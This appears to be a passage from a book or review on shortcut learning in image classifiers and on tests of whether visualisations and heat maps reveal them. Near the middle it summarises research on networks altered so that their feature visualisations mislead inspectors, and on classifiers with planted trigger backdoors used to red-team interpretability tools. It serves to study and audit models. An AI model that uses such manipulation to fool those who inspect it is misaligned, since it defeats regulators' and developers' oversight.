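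### Birds on the wrong background

Of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, only 240 show a bird on the wrong background. In Kirichenko and colleagues' main experiment, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 98.1%, with each combination of bird and background weighted by its share of the training set. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 74.9%.

They then replaced only the network's last layer, which turns features into class scores, and trained the new one on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network with information about the backgrounds. On portraits sorted by hair colour, where blond men are rare, the same procedure raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%.

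Like a probe, the new layer can only reweight features the network already has, so the original last layer must have given the bird's features too little weight. The method needs pictures in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to know about the shortcut first. Even with such pictures, overall accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 94.2%.

Reweighting was less effective at reducing the texture bias. Training only a new last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Some of the preference for texture therefore lies in the last layer, but much of it seems to lie in the features.

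UrbanCars is harder than Waterbirds because its pictures of cars contain two shortcuts, the background scene and another object near the car. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested ordinary training and last-layer retraining on both datasets and averaged the results over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On UrbanCars, ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.7% but only 47.7% on the worst group. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 66.2%. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8%. Retraining recovers much of the lost accuracy on both datasets, but a large gap remains on UrbanCars. The networks may have learned the cars less well than the birds, or the last layer may be unable to separate the car from two shortcuts at once.

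### A cue that spreads through the layers

Wang and Lu also traced where a shortcut acts inside the network. For each picture, they made a copy without the cue, for example with the same bird on a different background. They ran both through the classifier. At one layer at a time, they took the activations at the cue's original position in the first picture and replaced them with those from the copy, and then let the network finish its calculation. The share of the cue's effect that this removes is

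$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l}{z(x)-z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $z(x)$ is the logit for the original picture, $z(x^{\setminus q})$ the logit for the copy without cue $q$, and $z_l$ the logit after the replacement at layer $l$. Suppose that a water background raises the logit for "waterbird" from 5 to 8. If a replacement in an early layer brings it down to 5.3, $W_l$ is 2.7/3 = 0.9. If the same replacement in a late layer only brings it down to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1.

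They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's original position. In 80% to 89% of cases, depending on the dataset and network, the difference spread to other positions before the replacement stopped working. In 86% to 93% of cases, there was a point beyond which replacing the activations at the original position had little effect. The median depth of this point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network.

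Wang and Lu call this point lock-in, but the name overstates the finding. They explain that the information may still be removable after that point, though not from the place where it entered. Some of the effect also comes from the design of the networks. Units in later convolutional layers respond to larger areas of the picture, and a vision transformer often classifies the image using a separate summary token, in which case changing the image patches in the last layer makes no difference. The study also tested only cues whose location the researchers already knew.

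The result still matters for heat maps that use late layers, such as class activation maps. If information about the water has already spread to the positions that cover the bird, a map that highlights the bird may partly reflect the water. Wang and Lu also used the result to correct classifiers, by training a small module to replace the activations before the point of lock-in, with the layer chosen separately for each picture. This raised accuracy on the worst group to 93.8% on Waterbirds and 77.3% on UrbanCars, higher than last-layer retraining achieved on either dataset.

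### Changing the objective, and people who sort

None of these experiments changes the training objective, but Li, Kumar and Pathak did so on Waterbirds. Their generative classifier scored 79.4% on the worst combination of bird and background, far above the score for discriminative training. However, Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary discriminative network, which was pretrained on ImageNet, reached 74.9% on the same benchmark, and training a new last layer raised its score well above the generative classifier's. Starting from pretrained weights may therefore help about as much as changing the objective. Discriminative training encourages shortcuts when a network learns from scratch on a dataset full of them, but it doesn't make them inevitable.

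In their 2024 paper, Gavrikov and colleagues describe generative classifiers, which are made from image generators, as the only models known to match people's bias towards shape over texture. These classifiers also combine vision with language, so the generative objective may not fully explain the result. A cleaner test would be to train a generative and a discriminative version of the same network on the same pictures, without text.

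Psychologists have made a similar comparison with people. In *Category Learning by Inference and Classification* (1998), Yamauchi and Markman had some participants learn two categories of simple figures by sorting them, while others were given the category's name and filled in a missing feature. Those who filled in features learned more about what members of a category typically have in common. In *Diagnosticity and Prototypicality in Category Learning* (2004), Chin-Parker and Ross found that people who sorted were sensitive mainly to the features that told the categories apart, while those who filled in features also learned typical features that didn't distinguish the categories. The figures and creatures in these experiments are far simpler than photographs, and people do not learn by gradient descent. Still, both people and neural networks seem to learn mostly what separates the categories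 when they practise only sorting.

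## Tests of whether visualisations show what the classifier uses

An image synthesised to visualise a unit in a network can look like a wheel and still give people little idea of when that unit responds. To test how much such images reveal, researchers have asked people to use them to predict what a network does with other pictures. They have also planted shortcuts in classifiers, so they knew the right answer in advance, and checked whether people could find the shortcuts from the explanations.

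### Choosing the photograph that excites a unit more

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used channels of InceptionV1, the network with the car circuit. In each trial, participants saw two ImageNet photographs, one that excited a channel very strongly and one that excited it very weakly, and had to pick the one that excited it more. In two of the three conditions, they also saw reference images at the sides, nine showing what excites the channel most and nine showing what excites it least. These were synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method in one condition and were other photographs in the second. The third condition had no reference images.

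Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap in accuracy was wider, with 72% for synthesised images and 91% for photographs. With one reference image instead of 18, accuracy fell to about 65% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

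People who knew about convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Channels the researchers had picked for looking easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. This is some evidence against the worry that published visualisations show only the best cases.

Synthesised images therefore contain information about a unit, but less than a handful of photographs does. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since participants had to judge photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of these methods is to explain how a network handles natural pictures. That is reasonable, but the task doesn't test whether people know which part of a picture matters. Someone could match one yellow flower to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the colour or the petals.

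### Predicting the effect of covering a patch

Olah and colleagues had argued that synthesised images are better than photographs at separating what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. For example, if the reference images suggested that the channel responded to a dog's eye, they should choose the copy with the eye visible.

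The study tested 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. The crowd workers were right 60% of the time without reference images, 67% with synthesised images, and about 67% with photographs or a mixture of the two. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, which requires no reference images, was right 63% of the time. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the crowd workers.

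In another condition, the reference images were photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most to the channel. These should have pointed participants to the right feature, but accuracy was no higher. So the synthesised images may not be the only problem. Some channels may respond to things that people can't easily recognise in a new picture, even after seeing nine examples.

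The task also limited the scores. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation, and a square of fixed size may cover only part of a feature. But these limits applied to all kinds of reference image, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign of the special advantage that synthesised images were supposed to have.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

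Both experiments used a network from 2014. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because with more units they have less need for superposition. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the choice between two photographs for 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million photographs and others from 400 million.

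When the reference images were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all the networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate ones were no easier to interpret.

People did significantly better with synthesised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary one, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks produce more recognisable features. Photographs were still far more helpful.

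For two of the networks, the team also made the task harder by having participants judge photographs at the 99th percentile of a unit's activation, rather than the most extreme photographs in ImageNet. One photograph in a hundred activates the unit more strongly than these. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthesised images. Participants had evidently learned to recognise a unit's extreme cases but had learned little about its ordinary behaviour.

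This may be because units respond to different things at different strengths, as Olah suspected curve units do at low activation. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely, since the activations tapered off smoothly with no separate cluster at the top. But a polysemantic unit could produce a smooth distribution too. The study also covered only single units, so it can't show whether features spread over several units would be easier for people to interpret.

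### Networks that show the Mona Lisa

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined the images themselves, without human viewers, in *Don't trust your eyes*. They altered two standard networks so that the synthesised images no longer reflected how the units responded to photographs. In one network, a unit's image could show an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In the other, all 512 units in a layer produced nearly the same image, and accuracy did not change. This is possible because a network can respond differently to photographs and to synthesised images. A regulator who relied on such images to inspect a company's model could therefore be deceived.

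Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for producing deceptive visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues agree that their manipulations require bad intent and that most developers have none, but they argue that a method for inspecting networks shouldn't depend on good intentions. A network's responses to photographs and to synthesised images could also differ without anyone intending it, because the training loss depends on how the network responds to photographs and doesn't directly constrain how it responds to synthesised images that look nothing like them.

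To see whether they do, the team examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised ten images for each of ten classes and compared the activations these images produced in every layer with those produced by photographs. The comparison used rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active in both cases. They then put the result on a scale:

$$s=\frac{r_{\text{syn}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

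Here $r_{\text{syn}}$ is the average correlation between synthesised images and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, for example, $s$ would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. A synthesised cat would score 1 if the network processed it like a photograph of a cat, and 0 if it had no more in common with photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza does.

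The scores were close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The strangeness of the synthesised images doesn't seem enough to explain the low scores. The team also compared photographs from a collection that contains none of ImageNet's classes, and two of those photographs showing the same kind of object activated more similar units than a synthesised image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers.

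A mismatch in the early layers, which respond to edges and colours, is not very surprising. A synthesised cat could have unnatural colours and still show correctly that the class unit responds to pointed ears. The mismatch in the middle layers is more serious, because these layers contain the units for parts of objects, and a good picture of what the network recognises in cats should activate the same units as real cats do. The evidence comes from ten classes in one network, with one method of synthesis, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

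A misleading visualisation could also pass the check. Suppose that a unit responds only to grass, but its synthesised image shows a realistic cow standing on grass. The network would process this image much like a photograph of a cow, so the image would score well while wrongly suggesting that the unit responds to cows. Methods with strong image priors could pass in this way. VITAL would have an advantage because it adjusts an image until its activations resemble those of real photographs.

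### What the highest activation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that even a perfect search would reveal little about a unit by itself. In their model, a viewer receives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the two activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer then has to predict the activation $f(x)$ for any other image $x$. Pixel values and activations all lie between 0 and 1. Someone who ignored the images and always guessed halfway between the two activations would never be wrong by more than

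$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no method of reading the images can guarantee a smaller error. For any method and any unit, there is another unit with the same two images and activations for which the method is wrong by at least this much on some picture. This remains true if the viewer knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained to minimise an average loss, or that its activation only rises as the pixel values rise. The viewer can't even be sure whether a new picture's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

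For example, suppose two units respond to the amount of red in a picture, and each has an activation of 0 with no red and 1 when everything is red. The first might stay at 0 until half the picture is red and then climb to 1. The second might climb to 1 by the halfway point and stay there. Both have the same extreme images, but for a picture that is half red, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

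Reliable prediction is possible for very simple functions, such as a weighted sum of a single input. With more inputs, even a weighted sum can be impossible to recover from its visualisation. The search pushes every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the resulting image shows only the signs of the weights, not their sizes. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty on large pixel values would help because it makes the image proportional to the weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that such penalties could make prediction reliable in this case.

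The theorem concerns the worst case, and the researchers leave open how often training produces units that would mislead a viewer. People's 82% accuracy in the first experiment is therefore compatible with the proof. They may have guessed well because real units tend to behave in fairly regular ways, but they can't tell from the images alone when a unit is an exception. The argument also applies to photographs that strongly excite a unit, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs over synthesised images.

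If simplicity makes prediction possible, units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier for people to interpret. The team checked this for 84 units of InceptionV1, using the scores from Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment. They measured how much the search changed direction in its first steps. For a weighted sum, it would not change direction at all. Units with less turning were easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, based on the whole path of the search, showed no relationship, so the evidence is preliminary.

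### A hospital tag that nobody mentions

People who inspect a classifier usually want to know whether it relies on something it shouldn't, and they may not know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, so that the network learned to use the added feature as a shortcut.

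To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class and calculated

$$P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with the shortcut}\mid\text{answer was not } j \text{ without it})$$

where $j$ is the class that had the shortcut in training. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this probability was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

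The team then compared heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For dogs with a tag, the maps of networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the method. The maps of networks that did not rely on it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on the same pictures, so a map that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the network uses it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

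In a further experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw heat maps, and some saw the training pictures that most influenced an answer. Others saw concept scores, which measure how a class score responds to a concept the user chooses, much as Huang and colleagues' tool does for windows and wheels. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives the median ratings.

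| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Shortcut, no warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the classifier that used a shortcut. Heat maps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is neutral, and people who saw influential training pictures gave the sound classifier the same rating.

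Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, but are unreliable for finding an unsuspected one. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and suggests that some may be effective.

### Twelve planted triggers

Heat maps can highlight a shortcut only if it appears in the picture being inspected. Synthesised images don't have this limitation, because the search that produces them can in principle find a feature that nobody thought to include. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works by training a ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong answer in response to each of 12 triggers. Four were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley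 face that led to the answer "bullfrog". Four were textures or styles applied to the whole photograph, such as jaguar spots or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which led to "cicada".

The researchers applied seven existing methods of synthesis and two new ones to the classes that the triggers made the classifier predict. They showed the results to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best methods, people chose the right trigger less than half the time on average across the 12 triggers. The average was highest when people saw the images from all nine methods together, but the difference was not statistically significant.

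No method successfully revealed the textures and styles. This is a serious gap because ordinary classifiers rely partly on texture, as Burgert and colleagues found with ResNet-50 when they smoothed it away. Someone who looked for a classifier's features in synthesised images could easily conclude that it recognises objects only by their parts, when texture also plays a large role.

The image prior also made a large difference. Two of the methods maximised the same class score in the same network but represented the image differently during the search. The one that built the image from wave patterns was among the least successful methods, while the one that generated it with a small network was among the best. If the trigger is missing from a synthesised image, the search may therefore be the cause rather than the classifier.

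The team found the ten units in the penultimate layer that contributed most to each target class and synthesised an image for each unit. These images were less useful than images made for the class score itself, probably because several units together represented the trigger and many of the ten also responded to unrelated things.

For comparison, Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained pasted triggers. Most did not reliably mark the trigger better than a simple edge detector, even though having the trigger in the picture gave them an advantage.

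It isn't clear how these results carry over to shortcuts that arise by accident. A planted trigger tends to have an unusually strong effect on a network, which should make it easier to find than an ordinary shortcut. Choosing from a list of eight options is also easier than answering an open question. But there were only 12 triggers, and the results may depend on how the researchers designed the survey. They don't regard failure on this test as strong evidence that a method has no value.

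### The same background five times

An accurate explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) studied concept-based explanations, which show other pictures that activate a network in a similar way. The network probably uses a feature that all of these pictures share, and probably ignores one that varies between them.

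Fifty-nine people were shown the decisions of a simulated classifier that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures as an explanation. The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing were relevant to the danger, but the background was not. In each set of five, each feature either matched the original picture every time or varied. After each decision, participants rated how well the classifier had done its job, from 0 to 100.

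| Feature | Same in all five pictures | Varied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants preferred a classifier that relied only on the relevant features. They should also have preferred one whose pictures had varied backgrounds, since a classifier that relies on one background may fail with another. But the difference between varied and constant backgrounds was not statistically significant, and only five of the 59 people clearly preferred variation, while 14 preferred the same background. When the person's distance from the tracks varied, participants as a group gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, though one would expect that combination from a classifier that had learned a shortcut.

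Before the experiment, participants had learned from a video that pictures could be too similar and that this would raise doubts about whether the classifier could handle new situations. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have answered the easier question of whether the background matters to danger, instead of whether the classifier was using it. Some may also have noticed the repetition without thinking it a fault, because their task was to rate the classifier's work, not to list the features it used.

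The participants were not railway or AI experts, and the classifier was not real. But the problem would probably be harder to spot in practice, because the experiment repeated exactly the same background, while pictures from a real classifier might share only sunny weather or a rural setting.

### From a picture to a test

In the experiments with planted shortcuts, the researchers established what the classifier relied on by adding the tag or the fork and counting how often the answer changed, not by using visualisations. Zimmermann and colleagues knew which patch mattered because they had covered each part of the photograph and measured the activation. Claims about a classifier whose features are unknown should be tested in the same way. A visualisation can suggest that the classifier uses wheels, but researchers have to change the wheels or the network to find out whether it does. Geirhos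 and colleagues similarly recommend using synthesised images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

One of the new methods in Casper and colleagues' study includes this step. It first synthesises a patch that pushes the network towards a class, then searches a collection of natural pictures for those that activate the network in a similar way. It pastes these pictures into other photographs and keeps those best at changing the network's answer. This resembles Carter and colleagues' test with the baseball and the whale, except that a program chooses the patches. The method was among the most successful in the study, although it didn't solve the problem of textures either.

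Someone has to suspect the wheels or the hospital tag before they can test whether the classifier uses them. Visualisations are most useful for suggesting such features, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time taken to test it. They are much less reliable for ruling shortcuts out, because the methods in these studies often missed shortcuts that the researchers had deliberately added.

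## Shortcuts found in trained models and in use

Researchers planted the hospital tags and smiley faces in those tests, so the results can't show how often classifiers learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Finding that out requires checking each class in an ordinary dataset, including those where nothing looks wrong. Two groups have done this for ImageNet.

### Five features for each class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, began with 232 of the 1,000 classes. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the units of such networks often respond to things that people recognise. For each class $c$, they ranked the units in the last hidden layer by

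$$I_{cj}=w_{cj}\,\bar h_{cj}$$

where $\bar h_{cj}$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the training pictures that the network assigns to class $c$, and $w_{cj}$ is the unit's weight for that class. The researchers kept the top five units for each class, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and unit.

For each pair, crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the unit most, heat maps of those pictures, and versions altered to activate the unit even more. They also saw a definition of the class and example photographs. Five workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. The unit counted as a shortcut if most of them chose a separate object or the background. By this rule, 160 units (14%) were shortcuts, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were shortcuts.

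Singla and Feizi had picked the classes on which several models were most or least accurate, so 40% might not be typical. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) had workers label the other 768 classes in the same way, and 12% of the units for those classes were shortcuts. Across all of ImageNet, 630 of 5,000 units were shortcuts, and 357 of the 1,000 classes (36%) had at least one, so the first sample had exaggerated the problem only a little.

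The figure of 357 classes depends on the method. For each class, the workers judged only five of the layer's 2,048 units. Shortcuts were more common among the fourth- and fifth-ranked units than among higher-ranked ones, so judging more units per class would probably have turned up more. The workers could also label only what pictures and heat maps can show. On the other hand, a unit that adds to a logit doesn't necessarily change the network's answer.

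The same feature can be a shortcut for one class and a core feature for another. One unit, which seems to respond to mountains, was a shortcut for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but a core feature for "valley" and "volcano". *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) reports that 63.8% of the 630 shortcuts were core features of some other class. Most of these shortcuts are therefore ordinary, recognisable features that the network needs for one class and also uses for another.

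### Noise on the water

To see whether the labelled features affect an ordinary network, Singla and Feizi added noise to the regions that the heat maps marked. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any shortcut region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6.

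In 34 of the 93 classes with a shortcut, noise on some shortcut region did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core region. This comparison can overstate the model's reliance on shortcuts, because it may compare the most important shortcut with the least important part of the object. The shortcut and core tests also used different sets of pictures, and the marked regions could overlap.

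Singla and colleagues corrected both problems in a second test. They used the same pictures throughout and added noise either to the object or to everything around it. Their score is

$$\frac{A_o-A_b}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

where $A_o$ is the accuracy with the object left clear, $A_b$ the accuracy with only the surroundings left clear, and $\bar a$ the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average, so the score doesn't reward a model just for coping well with noise. Accuracies of 60% and 40% give 0.2, while 90% and 70% give 0.5.

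Across 42 trained models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and vision transformers 0.23. Both averages are positive, so these models typically depended more on the object than on its surroundings. Accuracy on clean pictures was a poor predictor of how much a model depended on the surroundings. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 were within 0.4 points of each other on clean pictures, but 9 points apart when the surroundings were noisy.

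### A feeder without a hummingbird

Noise makes a picture unlike anything in the training set, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show that water alone could produce the answer "drake". *Spurious Features Everywhere* used a stricter test, which a feature passes only if the classifier gives the class's label to real photographs that contain the feature but not the object.

The search again started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but looked at combinations of units. For each class, the method multiplies every activation in the last hidden layer by its weight for the class. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training pictures of that class differ most. The logit becomes a sum with one term per direction:

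$$o_c(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l(x)+\text{constant}$$

One direction for "hummingbird" separated pictures with a bird feeder from the rest. For each of the 1,000 classes, the researchers synthesised images for 128 directions and kept the ten directions whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A labeller marked a direction as a shortcut if its synthesised image mainly showed something other than the object, the five training pictures with the highest values along it all contained that thing, and the heat maps highlighted areas outside the object. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class. A second person then checked the results, leaving 322 shortcuts in 233 classes.

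The team then searched nine million photographs for ones with the shortcut but not the object. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, classified feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They classified feeders as "hummingbird" even when there were bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers kept only photographs that all four networks misclassified, so the results show that a feeder can trigger the class but not how often it does.

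A feeder is visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%, but it is strong evidence for the class because feeders hardly ever appear in other classes. If feeders appeared in 15% of hummingbird pictures and 0.01% of the others (an invented figure), seeing one would add ln(1,500), or about 7.3, to the log-odds of "hummingbird", compared with 3.86 for the wheel in the earlier example. A classifier can therefore learn a strong shortcut from a small part of a class, and testing it on pictures from the same source will not reveal the problem.

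The two surveys of ImageNet often disagree. *Spurious Features Everywhere* selected 100 of its shortcuts, each from a different class, for a set of test pictures. For 46 of those classes, including "hummingbird" and "dumbbell", the survey that used single units had found no shortcut. Both surveys therefore probably missed many. The shortcut for "dumbbell" also shows that something other than a dumbbell can trigger that class, which was still uncertain from the synthesised images with the arm.

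A third method has since found two of the same shortcuts in a vision transformer. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a sparse network to imitate part of the transformer's calculation, then used its weights to measure how strongly one feature feeds into another. They looked for features that were strongly connected to a class but rarely appeared with it in a mixed collection of pictures. The method picked out graffiti for "freight car" and the feeder for "hummingbird". The agreement is encouraging, though they show only these two classes.

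### How newer models score

Spurious ImageNet, the test set built from the 100 shortcuts, has 75 photographs for each, all showing the shortcut without the object. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the 100 classes. For the hummingbird class, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen picture of a real hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" probability than a randomly chosen picture of a feeder. A classifier that ignored the shortcuts should score close to 1, and one that could not tell pictures of the objects from pictures of the shortcuts would score 0.5.

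| Model | Training before ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | None | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| ResNet-101 | None | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | None | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | Very large image collections | 89.8% | 0.919 |

Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, helped both networks in the table. One possible reason, based on the likelihood-ratio argument, is that bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are separate classes in the larger collection, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. But flags and shop fronts still strongly affected the "flagpole" and "bookshop" classes, and even the most accurate model in the table scored far below perfect.

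The comparison is somewhat unfair to networks trained only on ImageNet. A photograph entered the test set only if at least two of four networks had misclassified it. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, which may partly explain why the larger ConvNeXt scored below the much older ResNet-50.

### Otters on land

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the 630 shortcuts without collecting new pictures. They sorted the photographs in each class by how strongly the shortcut units responded:

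$$s_c(x)=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{j\in S_c}\frac{h_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{\sigma_{cj}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of shortcut units for class $c$, $h_j(x)$ is the activation of unit $j$, and $\mu_{cj}$ and $\sigma_{cj}$ are the average and standard deviation of that activation within the class. Otters in water rank at the top of the list and otters on land at the bottom.

All 89 models tested did worse on the ten lowest-ranked pictures in each class than on the ten highest-ranked, by 10 to 30 points on average. Pictures without the usual surroundings may be harder for other reasons too, such as an animal's unusual pose. But the same classes tended to have large gaps in different models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between models. Both results suggest that the training pictures matter more than the design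 of the network.

In this test, CLIP classified ImageNet pictures without further training, and it was more accurate on pictures without the shortcuts than expected from the trend for other models. But in the noise test, transformer versions of CLIP used in the same way had depended on the surroundings more than any other models. Both results can hold, because a model can use the water around an otter when it is there and still recognise an otter on land. The noise test shows which regions affect an answer, while the real photographs show whether the model can manage without the usual surroundings.

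In about 16% of the classes, models did worse when the shortcut was present. For "car wheel", where the shortcut is the body of a car, accuracy was 54 points lower on pictures where the body was prominent, apparently because the body is also a core feature of several classes of car. Many of the pictures where a shortcut lowered accuracy contain more than one labelled kind of object. In the five classes with the largest reversals, 80% of the pictures with the strongest shortcuts contained several labelled kinds, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Some of the models' "mistakes" are therefore reasonable answers that don't match the dataset's label.

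### A tag in the corner

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found the best-known shortcut in a trained classifier. Many of the horse photographs in its training collection had the same photographer's tag printed in a corner, and the classifier was using the tag to recognise horses. A single heat map that highlights a corner could easily be mistaken for noise, so they made heat maps for many horse pictures and used an algorithm to group those with similar layouts. In one group, the maps consistently highlighted the tag.

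They then tested the finding by changing the pictures. Without the tag, the classifier no longer recognised a horse, and when the tag was pasted on to a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. Grouping the heat maps had led them to suspect the tag, whereas people looking at single explanations often don't suspect a shortcut. The method suits a tag that stays in one corner, but it might work less well for a shortcut that moves around the picture or covers all of it.

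### X-rays from another hospital

Singla and colleagues cite two medical cases. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that a network trained to detect pneumonia had learned to identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, partly from the metal token already mentioned. It did poorly on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data. In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that a network trained to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays used text markers on the images.

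An invented example shows why the hospital is such a useful cue. Suppose a network learns from equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 40% of the X-rays from the first show pneumonia but only 2% of those from the second. Someone who knew only which hospital each X-ray came from, and rated all those from the first as more suspicious, would have an AUC of 0.79 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, counting ties as half. At a third hospital, all the X-rays would get the same rating and the AUC would be 0.5. The usual test, on X-rays set aside from the training hospitals, would not reveal the problem.

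A network can recognise the hospital without using that information for the diagnosis. The pneumonia network's poor results at other hospitals make it likely that it did use it, but hospitals also differ in their patients and machines, which can lower accuracy without any shortcut. Moving the token from one X-ray to another would distinguish between these explanations.

### The dataset and the camera

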